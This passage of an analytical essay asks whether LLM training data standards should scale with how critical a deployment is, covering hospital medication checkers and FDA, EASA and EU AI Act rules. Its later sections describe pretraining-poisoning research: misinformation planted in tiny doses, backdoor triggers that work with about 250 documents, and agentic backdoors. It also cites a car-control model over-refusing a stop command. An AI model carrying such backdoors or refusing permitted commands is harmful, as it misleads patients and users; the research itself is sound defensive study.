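# Should training data standards scale with how critical the deployment is?

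## The question, and the argument for stricter data

A large language model is trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict text from a corpus, a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web, that developers measure in tokens (words or parts of words). Pretraining produces a base model, and post-training then shapes how that model behaves, including which instructions it follows or refuses. Developers commonly build many products on one base model, so a hospital ward assistant and a public chatbot can share a corpus, with all its errors and gaps. In other fields, regulators and engineers set stricter requirements for a component when its failure could kill someone. For language models, it is an open question whether critical uses need stricter standards for pretraining data, or whether developers should address safety in the later stages.

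### A hospital choosing a model

A hospital might want an assistant to check each medication order for wrong doses, dangerous combinations and drugs that do not suit the patient before the pharmacist releases the drug. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that medication errors cause between 1,700 and 22,000 deaths a year in the UK. Most existing checking software works from fixed rules and raises many irrelevant alerts. Doctors override as many as 95% of the alerts, according to *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

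The hospital could take a general-purpose model that has already been post-trained and adapt it to the job. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested this approach at a Chinese teaching hospital. They ran Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on the hospital's own server. For each prescription, a program looked up the drugs' package inserts and added the relevant passages to the model's input. This is a simple form of retrieval, which gives a model documents to read at the time of use and leaves the training corpus unchanged.

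The hospital could also use a model trained on different data. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, pretrained the Lang1 models on 80 billion tokens of patient records from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet. Even in this purpose-built corpus, only about 11% of the text was clinical. A cheaper option is continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model to predict more text from one field. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) describes this as the typical way of fitting a general model to clinical work, with hospital notes and abstracts of biomedical papers as the extra text. Developers can also use data filtering, which removes selected documents or tokens from a corpus before or during training.

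### Criticality belongs to the use

How critical the medication checker is depends on what the hospital decides to use it for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach in draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines model risk as a combination of two factors. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong, and model influence is how much the decision rests on the model's output compared with other evidence. The guidance adds that model risk is "not risk intrinsic to the model".

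Two worked examples in the guidance show how the factors combine. In one, a drug under trial sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone determines which participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other, an AI system checks whether each vial of an injectable drug holds the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high, but the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from every batch. That lowers the model's influence, so the model risk is medium.

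The same reasoning applies in a hospital. A model that drafts a letter about an appointment has low criticality. Its criticality is higher if it flags doses for a pharmacist who works each one out independently, and higher still if it sets the dose with nobody checking. The same model, trained on the same corpus, could do all three. Criticality also varies among uses in cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) lists uses of language models that range from voice recognition for the entertainment system to turning a spoken command into steering.

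Adding a human reviewer lowers the model's influence only if the reviewer's judgement is independent of the model, and it may not be. In an experiment by Ong and colleagues, pharmacists working alone identified 52% of the dosing errors in a set of test cases. With the model's help they identified 43%, although they did better with it on every other category of error. Only six pharmacists took part and the overall differences were not statistically significant, so the figures are weak evidence of the effect's size, but they are still a reason not to count a pharmacist's approval as a full second check.

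### High stakes of two kinds

People who call for stricter data in "high-stakes" AI can mean AI whose errors would do serious harm or AI that people could misuse. The medication checker is the first kind, since everyone involved wants the right answer and the danger is that the model gives a wrong one. Models of the second kind are dangerous because they could give correct answers to someone who means harm.

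These worries can justify opposite choices of training data. The medication checker needs information on which doses are lethal and which drug combinations stop a patient's breathing, or it cannot catch them. A developer worried about poisoners might want to keep the same information out of a public chatbot. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) similarly filtered a corpus to remove text on biology that could help with weapons as well as with medicine. They also point to a possible compromise for models that stay on the developer's servers, which is to leave the sensitive knowledge out of training and let the model retrieve it from a separate database for trusted users. A hospital pharmacy would presumably count as trusted, but catching lethal doses would then depend on retrieval working every time.

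Military uses combine the two worries. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) make the most forceful case for separate data in critical uses, focusing on intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where commercial general-purpose models are finding customers. To limit misuse, they want policymakers to consider removing personal data from the corpora of commercial models, because an adversary could use such models to find and target people. They also worry about failure in use, because somebody may have tampered with the data behind a commercial model, so they want armed forces to assess whether they can build their own models without commercial sources. Yet a surveillance system runs on personal data, so a military corpus would probably contain the kind of material they want removed from commercial ones. The content of a stricter standard therefore depends on which harm it is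 meant to prevent.

### Better evidence or different data

A second ambiguity in the debate is whether "data standards" means evidence standards or content standards. An evidence standard requires developers to prove where the data came from, how accurate it is, what it covers and how it was processed. A content standard requires the corpus to include or exclude certain material. A developer could document an ordinary web corpus thoroughly without changing it, or train only on medical textbooks and keep no records.

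The FDA guidance contains some of both. It calls for data that are relevant (representative of the patients or process in question) and reliable (accurate, complete and traceable). Relevance concerns the content of the data, but the guidance uses model risk to set how fully a company must describe its data and how it managed them. The agency may ask for very little of this for a low-risk model, and for everything on its list and more for a high-risk one.

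In *Mind the Gap*, the demand for evidence becomes a demand for different data. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker treat traceability, a documented record of everything that went into a system, as a core requirement of military and safety-critical engineering. Commercial models do not meet it, since neither the sources of their web text nor the people who labelled and rated their data are fully known. They conclude that military and commercial models may therefore have to be separate. This is reasonable if nobody can document a web-scale corpus to the required level, because only a smaller, different corpus would then pass. If such documentation is feasible, developers could meet the standard without changing the content of the corpus.

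### The argument in five premises

The case for a content standard that rises with criticality needs five premises.

1. The more a failure costs, the stronger the assurance that a use needs.
2. Some failures that matter begin in the pretraining corpus.
3. Post-training does not reliably repair them.
4. A different corpus would reduce them without causing worse ones.
5. Whoever chooses the corpus can know the use.

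An evidence standard requires only premises 1 and 2 and a developer who can keep records. Developers can keep records without knowing whether the customer will be a hospital or a games company.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, and safety rules in several industries already build on it. The medication studies offer some support for premise 2. Normand and colleagues ran a general-purpose model over the records of 277 National Health Service patients, and a clinician graded the results. The model repeatedly misdescribed one brand of heart drug, wrongly calling it an opioid, a calcium channel blocker and a product containing clopidogrel in separate cases. Another patient had prescriptions for ramipril 2.5 mg and ramipril 1.25 mg, and the model recommended stopping one as a duplicate. The doctor had intended both, because no single tablet gives 3.75 mg. The researchers attribute failures like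 the second to British prescribing conventions that rarely appear in sources available for training. If so, filtering the training data cannot fix these failures, because the necessary text is missing. Someone would have to add it, and perhaps write it first.

Ong and colleagues likewise mention a broad corpus, with no special curation of drug information, as a possible reason for the poor results on dosing. This is a conjecture, because they did not compare models with different corpora. They also point out that dosing practice varies between regions and institutions, which would cause problems with any corpus.

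The evidence for premise 3 is mostly about misuse. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it is hard to change a model's internal knowledge deeply enough through post-training to stop an attacker from recovering it with further training. Khlaaf and colleagues say that attackers could bypass any fine-tuning or guardrails that a military adds. Pharmacists who use a model to check doses are not attacking it, so neither point shows that post-training would fail to correct ordinary dosing errors. However, post-training can introduce faults. When Feakins and colleagues tested four commercial models in a voice-driven car-control program, one refused an instruction to stop. They interpret this as over-refusal, a side effect of training a model to refuse harmful requests. It is not clear that cleaner pretraining data would have prevented it.

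Premise 4 is where arguments from high stakes tend to assume what they need to prove. Wasi (2026), in *Position*, offers a formal version for medicine. Let $C$ be the cost of an error, $T$ the number of tasks that a general model handles, and $P_g$ and $P_s$ the accuracy of the general and the specialised model. The general model's total risk is $T(1-P_g)C$ and the specialised model's risk on its single task is $(1-P_s)C$. Dividing one by the other gives

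$$\frac{R_{general}}{R_{special}} = \frac{T(1-P_g)}{1-P_s}$$

and Wasi concludes that general models amplify risk as errors become more costly. But $C$ has cancelled, so the ratio is the same whether a mistake costs a pound or a life. The factor $T$ is there only because the formula sets one model doing many jobs against another doing one. A hospital with $T$ jobs would need $T$ specialised models, and $T$ would then cancel too. What remains is $(1-P_g)/(1-P_s)$, which favours the specialised model only if it is more accurate. Suppose it is right 97% of the time and the general model 95%: the general model makes five errors for every three. Swap the accuracies and the result flips, and a high $C$ then becomes a reason to avoid the specialised model. High stakes make it more important to pick the better corpus, but they do not tell anyone which corpus that is.

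Researchers have tested for years whether specialized models outperform general ones, with mixed results. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small models with clinical pretraining beat much larger general models that were given only instructions and examples. In tests by Normand and colleagues, a medical version of Google's Gemma model did better than the plain version, but both did worse than a smaller general-purpose model from OpenAI. Even Khlaaf and colleagues, who want the option of exclusively military models explored, concede that such models would not fix the inaccuracy of neural networks.

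Premise 5 used to be true almost by definition. When a hospital commissioned a model to predict one outcome from one kind of record, whoever gathered the data knew what it was for. Feakins and colleagues describe how general-purpose models changed this. A carmaker could once demand traceable choices from data collection through to testing. Now it buys a model whose developer had no particular vehicle in mind, and it has no say over the data. The premise still holds for a hospital system that pretrains on its own records, and for anyone who does continued pretraining for a known use. It is currently false for the base model under most products.

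### The rival view

The main alternative to stricter training data is for developers to train one broad base model and for each deployer to add the post-training, retrieval, testing and monitoring that its own use requires. This approach accepts that critical uses need stronger assurance, but relies on deployers to add it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described an early version for healthcare, in which a single model would serve as a store of knowledge that hospitals could adapt to many tasks, from reading patient records to answering patients' questions.

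Much of this view's appeal comes from how criticality is defined. If the risk arises from how a model is used, it makes sense to control it where someone knows what that use is. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes the related point that nobody can assess a model's safety properties apart from its surrounding system and setting.

Of the 178 failures that Normand and colleagues catalogued, only 25 (14%) were factual errors. The rest were failures to reason about the case at hand. For example, an 80-year-old woman with heart failure and documented frailty had come off four heart drugs nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them, as the guidelines for a younger patient might. Even flawless medical training text would contain those guidelines. Data probably plays a larger part than the 14% suggests, since another 30 failures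 concerned how British care works in practice, where the researchers suspect gaps in the training sources. Including those raises the share to about 31%. However, the patient records held only coded entries and no free-text notes, so some of the missing context was unavailable to any model.

Retrieval can also supply facts that the corpus lacks or has wrong. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, adding package inserts cut the share of prescriptions on which the model asserted something false from 19.7% to 4.7%. Pharmacists classified 82.6% of prescriptions correctly alone and 97.2% with the assistant. The inserts are traceable, and staff can correct one by editing a single database record, so the hospital gets much of what an evidence standard requires without changing the corpus. The cases were fairly simple, with a median of two drugs per prescription, and none contained a clinically significant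 drug interaction. Ong and colleagues used more complex hospital cases, with a median of 13 medication orders each. Retrieval improved every model except the best one, whose accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. One explanation they offer is that a model may not follow retrieved information that conflicts with what it learned in pretraining. The models in that study are now several generations old, but if the explanation is right, the corpus still matters after the hospital has added its documents.

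Deliberate tampering is a harder problem for the rival view. Khlaaf and colleagues point to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in web pages that developers are likely to collect. They also point to hidden triggers, which change a model's behaviour only when a certain input appears. A hospital that tests its checker on a few hundred ordinary prescriptions would be unlikely to set off such a trigger.

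## How safety rules already grade data by criticality

Aircraft engineers already require stronger proof for functions whose failure would do more harm, which is the first premise of the argument for stricter data. They identify the worst outcome if a function failed, and the severity of that outcome determines the function's development assurance level, from A down to E. The level determines how much the developer must prove. For ordinary software, developers follow the DO-178C standard, which has more objectives at the higher levels.

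| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 69 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The counts for A, B and C are similar, but the tests get more demanding from C to A. At level C, the developer's tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also take every decision in the program both ways, and at level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the result by itself. Higher levels also require someone other than the author to do more of the checking. The standard does not require different code at level A, so the same routine could serve at levels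 D and A, but the developer would have to show far more about it at A.

### From code to data

This method relies on engineers being able to trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that in machine learning, training produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace that design directly to a requirement. Part of the proof therefore has to come from the data.

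The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described how this could work in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. A company seeking approval first defines the model's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it must work. It then writes quality requirements for its data. The data-management objectives require it to find sources that suit the domain, check the labels, prepare the data, keep independent sets for training, validation and testing, and verify all of this against its own requirements.

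EASA grades each objective by assurance level. Depending on the level, the company must satisfy the objective with independence, must satisfy it without independence, or may choose whether to satisfy it. Most of the data objectives appear to apply at every level in EASA's table. Even at the lowest level, the company must collect data that suit the function. Three objectives appear to become optional at the two lowest levels: a record of how the company cleaned the raw data, a record of how it turned them into input features, and a final check that the domain and the data sets were appropriate.

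EASA currently accepts no machine learning at levels A and B, the top of the scale, or at the higher levels for air traffic software. It has little operational experience with such systems, and there is no agreed way to show compliance with some of the harder objectives. Even flawless training data would not get a model into a level A function. Aircraft designers can often give a component a lower level if a second, independent component would also have to fail before anyone was harmed, but EASA has ruled this out for now within the machine-learning part of a system. For aircraft, the data scale therefore runs only from level D to level C.

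The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still some way off. In November 2025 EASA proposed a first set, NPA 2025-07, to bring the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for that work, uses Issue 02 of the concept paper as the basis. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules) and automation that runs with no person present. EASA had postponed large language models in Issue 02, and its announcement of Issue 03 does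 not mention them.

ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324, is the industry standard that would supply the detailed methods. In August 2025 its drafters were reviewing about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, in which people or programs supply the right answer for each training example, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It also stops at level C. Pretraining on web text has no separate set of right answers, so a language model would probably fall outside the first edition. Within its scope, the draft follows the older pattern, in which the effect of a failure on safety determines which objectives apply and which records the developer must produce.

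### What complete and representative data would be

EASA asks for data that are complete and representative. A data set is complete if it covers all the conditions in the operational design domain. It is representative if those conditions appear in the right proportions and the developer sampled them independently of one another.

One of EASA's suggested tests for completeness is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. For a camera system that finds the runway during landing, the boxes might be defined by distance, height, angle of approach, time of day and visibility. Splitting each of these five into ten bands would give 100,000 boxes. An empty box is a combination of conditions missing from the data, and the developer can fill it by collecting more images, altering existing ones or generating synthetic ones.

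To check that data is representative, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, which can show, for example, whether the times of day in the data match those in real operations. For images and other complicated inputs, it also describes a function that estimates the probability that a data set came from the intended domain. The developer must show that this estimate is high for data from inside the domain and low for data from outside it.

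The two demands can conflict. A developer who adds hundreds of landings in fog to fill gaps in the data ends up with a higher share of foggy landings than pilots actually encounter. EASA gives no general rule for resolving this. It expects companies to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement.

Counting boxes also quickly becomes impossible, since twenty parameters instead of five would give $10^{20}$ boxes. For testing the trained model's performance, EASA asks only for coverage of every pair of parameters. Twenty parameters make 190 pairs, or 19,000 combinations with ten bands per parameter, which a company could manage. But EASA also wants evidence that the model is stable across the whole domain, and supplying it for complex domains is still a serious engineering problem, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage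 for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026).

Language inputs are much harder to cover than landings. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take about $10^{470}$ forms, and no obvious short list of parameters captures what matters about them. A hospital could still draw up such a list for one job. For the medication checker, it might include the patient's age and kidney function, the number of drugs, how each is given and whether any of them interact. The hospital could arrange those parameters in a grid and look for gaps in its *test* cases. The outpatient trial by Liu and colleagues would have had a conspicuous gap, since none of its prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction. A grid for the pretraining corpus is much harder to imagine, because the corpus was never a sample of medication orders.

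### The medication checker, graded twice

The FDA's draft guidance sets out a seven-step process based on model risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. A company states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role in answering it, rates the risk, plans checks that match it, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

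If the model falls short, the FDA lets the company choose among several remedies, one of which is adding development data. The company can also test more rigorously, bring in other evidence so that it relies less on the model, put controls around the model, change the modelling approach, narrow the model's role, or abandon the model.

The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in July 2026, eighteen months after issuing it. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency agreed on ten broader principles for AI in drug development, which also take a risk-based approach (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*).

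This guidance concerns evidence that companies submit about drugs, so it doesn't cover a hospital's medication checker, but its method is easy to apply to one. Suppose that a pharmacist independently works out every order, including the ones that the checker passes. Including those orders matters because the checker's worst failure is not flagging a lethal dose, and a pharmacist who looks only at its alerts will never see that dose. If the review covers every order, the model's influence is low. The consequence of a wrong decision is still high, so the model risk is medium, as in the FDA's example of the injectable drug.

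Now take the pharmacist away. The consequence is the same, but the decision rests entirely on the model, and the risk is high.

EASA's approach to AI tools creates a wider gap between the requirements for reviewed and unreviewed tools. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed that a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on an output without verifying it, the tool needs qualification to match the risk. By analogy, the reviewed checker might not need formal assurance. For the unreviewed checker, an overdose that kills one patient resembles a hazardous failure on the aviation scale, which would put the checker at level B, where EASA does not yet accept machine learning.

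The lower grade for reviewed output is justified only if the review is effective. EASA warns in the same paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". In a small example from the study by Ong and colleagues, pharmacists caught fewer dosing errors with the model's help than without it. A hospital that wanted the lower grade would have to show that its pharmacists still judge independently when they are busy and the checker is usually right.

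The checker needs the same knowledge of doses and interactions in both cases, but the hospital has to provide a different amount of evidence before relying on it.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a coarser scale, on which a system is either high-risk or not. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and test sets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. This requirement should catch errors like the duplicate-prescription error that Normand and colleagues found, since they attributed it to British prescribing conventions.

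Article 10 pairs these demands about content with demands for evidence and good management. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, must deal properly with where the data came from, how it cleaned and labelled them, what it assumed they measure and what gaps remain. It must also look for "possible biases that are likely to affect the health and safety of persons", along with biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, links this clause to EASA's own objective on unfair bias. The Act does not apply Article 10 to aircraft directly, so EASA's rules have to apply its requirements instead.

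All these duties apply as soon as a system counts as high-risk. Article 10 has no equivalent of the steps from level D to level C, although a provider could argue that the meaning of "sufficiently" representative depends on the system's purpose.

The duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

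### A component trained by someone else

All of these rules work best when a company collects a limited set of data for a function it has already defined. EASA's guidance states this assumption explicitly, describing models as "generally trained for specific tasks on specific data sets". But a hospital or carmaker that buys a large language model gets a component trained on trillions of tokens for no particular function, and the supplier will probably not let the buyer see the training data.

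EASA's procedure for off-the-shelf models applies the data-management objectives only to the test set, which the buyer must assemble to the usual standard of completeness and representativeness. The objectives do not apply to the supplier's training data. This is surprisingly lenient, given that EASA states in its 2026 conference paper that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

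EASA asks for some of the missing proof in a separate group of objectives on the learning process. These cover matters such as bounds on performance with new data, whether training is reproducible and how stable the learning algorithm is. A buyer can meet many of them from the supplier's documentation. If the documentation is inadequate, the objectives apply in full, and a buyer probably could not meet them without the corpus or the means to repeat the training. Most of these objectives appear to be optional at the two lowest levels and required from level C upwards. If so, an opaque pretrained model might be acceptable at level D on the basis of a good test set, but would fail at level C unless its supplier provided evidence that language model suppliers do not normally produce.

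Another of EASA's objectives requires the buyer to identify and deactivate the model functions it will not use. This makes sense for a vision package that can detect both aircraft and birds, but it fits a general-purpose model poorly. Nobody knows how to switch off everything in a language model except its knowledge of drug doses, and even if someone could, the checker might depend on some of what they removed.

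A buyer that retrains the model for its own task must meet more requirements. EASA applies nearly all of the data-management objectives to the new training data and still requires the buyer to analyse what the original model can do. A company that fine-tunes on 10,000 of its own records would have to justify those records in detail, but could rely on the supplier's documentation for the far larger corpus used to train the original model.

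Makers of medical software have dealt with a similar problem for twenty years. Their main standard, IEC 62304, has a category called "software of unknown provenance". It covers generally available software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device, such as an operating system, and older software without adequate development records. A commercial language model fits the first description and, from the buyer's side, often the second.

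IEC 62304 allows manufacturers to use such software, with duties that increase with the harm a failure could cause. For every class of device, the manufacturer must record which component and version it uses. If a failure could injure someone, it must also specify what the component has to do and what it needs to run, and check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could lead to a dangerous situation. If a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, it must also identify how to keep risky parts of the software separate from the rest. The standard never requires the manufacturer to obtain the source code or commission a purpose-built replacement.

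This works tolerably for an operating system, which has a written specification and a public list of bugs. A language model has no useful equivalent of either. Nobody can publish a list of the drugs it is wrong about, and a supplier that runs the model on its own servers may replace it without the manufacturer noticing. The manufacturer can specify that the model must identify unsafe doses, but can only find out whether it does by testing. As in EASA's procedure, assurance depends mostly on the test set.

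It is harder to say whether Article 10 covers the pretraining corpus, and a lawyer could defend either answer. One argument that it does is that the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which includes pretraining data. The effect on the patient is also the same whichever company did the pretraining. On this reading, the provider of a high-risk system must vouch for data it cannot inspect, and hardly any system built on a commercial language model could comply without the model supplier's help.

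The argument that Article 10 does not cover a general-purpose model's training data rests on the structure of the Act. Article 10 binds the provider of the high-risk system and measures data against that system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose corpus does not have. The Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which requires their providers to inform the companies that build on them. Under the Act, if a provider develops a high-risk system without training a model, only the test data have to meet the criteria. A company that buys a finished model and adds instructions and retrieval could claim to be in that position. This narrower reading fits the rest of the Act, but its result is odd. A firm that trains a small model on its own records must prove that they are relevant and representative, while a competitor that buys a model trained on most of the web does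 not have to prove this about the model's training data.

### Evidence rises with the stakes, and content follows the function

Existing practice in several industries supports the first premise well, including under rules written independently of the debate about language models. It gives much less support to the idea that a more critical use needs different data. Where the rules set requirements for the content of data, they base them on the job the system will do. EASA asks for data that match the operational design domain at both level C and level D, and Article 10 refers to the intended purpose. The higher grades mainly add records, tests and independent checks.

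A stricter evidence standard can still change a corpus indirectly, usually by adding to it, because a company that has to prove completeness will sometimes discover that its data are incomplete and have to collect more. These rules do call for companies to correct errors and deal with biases and outliers, but none requires a company to leave out material merely because it belongs to another field, so a rule that a hospital model must learn only from medical text would be new.

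A company can also satisfy many of these rules without changing the data, by making the decision depend less on the model. The FDA explicitly offers this option, and EASA's treatment of verified tools has the same effect. For a hospital using a commercial model without access to its training data, adding a second independent check is often the cheapest way to reach an acceptable grade.

The hospital cannot take that route when there is no time for a check or nobody competent to make one. It then needs evidence that only the supplier has. If the supplier cannot provide it, the hospital has to either go without the model or find one with a documented corpus. Advocates of purpose-built military models start from the same problem. But missing records do not show that the corpus is at fault, and a model can still learn the wrong dose from a well-documented corpus.

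## Faults that begin in the pretraining corpus

When a model recommends a wrong dose, researchers usually can't tell whether the mistake came from its corpus. The medication researchers suspected gaps in the training data but did not test this by training a second model on different text. Researchers get better evidence for premise 2, that some failures begin in pretraining, by planting a fault in a corpus and comparing the resulting model with one trained on the original. Because they know what they planted, they can also test premise 3 by checking whether later training removes it.

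### Medical misinformation in very small doses

Alber, Yang and colleagues published the best-known medical experiment in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They used The Pile, a public corpus that includes web text and medical papers from PubMed. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics in each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications), which together appeared in about 4.5% of the corpus's documents. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, write convincing false articles, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field with these articles. Models trained on the altered corpora gave more false answers about the targeted topics and more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles had not covered.

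The team then lowered the dose. According to a sentence Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles needed cost $5 to generate. The quoted sentence does not specify whether the rise is relative or in percentage points. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, adds that the harmful text came in response to adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke failures. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained errors at the same dose, but some of those errors might have occurred without the false articles, since any model makes some. The small dose had a measurable effect, but it is unclear how often a pharmacist would encounter it.

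Standard tests did not detect the damage, and this is the most important result for a hospital. The altered models scored about the same as the controls on five medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose its medication checker by those scores would have had no reason to prefer the clean model.

According to TechSpot, the researchers also tried to repair the models afterwards with better prompts and instruction tuning, without success. A check outside the model worked better. A program picked out the medical terms in each answer and compared the claims with a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which condition. NYU Langone, where the team is based, reports that this screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The review gives an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that were correct. Together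 the two figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm, a respectable rate compared with existing medication-checking software. However, the screen can only check claims that appear in a model's output. If a medication checker does not flag a lethal order, there is no claim to compare with the graph.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of the study, concludes that models must train on accurate information to give safe answers. This goes further than the experiment supports, because the unaltered corpus used as the control also contained plenty of errors.

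### A count or a percentage

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. They assumed that a corpus 20 times larger needs 20 times as much false text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption for a different kind of fault, the hidden trigger, or backdoor. In the simple backdoor they chose, a trigger phrase makes the model write gibberish.

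The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all. They measured the fault by comparing the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded writing. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100.

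The planted text came to about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about the same. The researchers attribute this to larger models learning from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. They found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model with a different planted fault, a switch from English to German. They found it again in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made almost no difference.

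If harm depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the corpus, a purity standard written as a percentage gets weaker as the corpus grows. For example, if a regulator allows at most 0.001% planted text and each planted document has 1,680 tokens, the average in the experiment, a corpus ten times larger can contain ten times as many planted documents and still meet the standard.

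| Corpus | Planted documents that a 0.001% limit allows | Limit needed to stay below 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | about 70 | 0.0014% |
| 260 billion tokens | about 1,550 | 0.000065% |
| 15 trillion tokens | about 89,000 | 0.0000011% |

Filtering also gets harder as the corpus grows. If a developer collects 260 billion tokens from the web, including 500 planted documents, the filter must catch 80% of those documents to leave only 100. A corpus 50 times larger, drawn from the same kinds of pages, would contain 25,000 planted documents, and the filter would have to catch 99.6% of them. If only their share of the corpus mattered, and not their number, catching 80% would be enough in both cases.

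The last row of the table goes well beyond the evidence, since the largest corpus in the experiment had 260 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar threshold for a more complicated behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models to operate a computer and planted a harmful action. Their largest model still sometimes performed it when planted text made up 500,000 of 100 billion tokens (0.0005%), close to the 420,000 planted tokens in the earlier study.

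For general damage to a model's quality, the percentage does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training text and compared each model with a matched clean one. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a simple, smooth model of learning, $a$ would be 2. Corrupted text shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and because the clean model sits at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is almost flat, the loss rises only with the square of the shift.

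The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. A learner that discounts unusual examples limits the influence of corrupted text but also loses some rare, genuine information. In their simplified mathematical model, this trade-off gives an exponent of $q/(q+2)$ when data and parameters grow in proportion, and $2-2/q$ when data are ample, where a higher $q$ means fewer extreme examples. With $q=4$, removing 99% of the corrupted text cuts the damage by a factor of about 22 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. An imperfect filter therefore prevents most of the general damage but could still leave enough documents for a backdoor.

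Neither study settles which rule medical misinformation follows. A trigger phrase appears nowhere in ordinary text, so nothing else in the corpus contradicts what the planted documents teach about it. Many true claims about vaccines contradict the false ones, so the share of false claims probably matters more there. If the corpus has only a few dozen pages about a rarely prescribed drug, a handful of false pages would be a large share.

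### What filters catch

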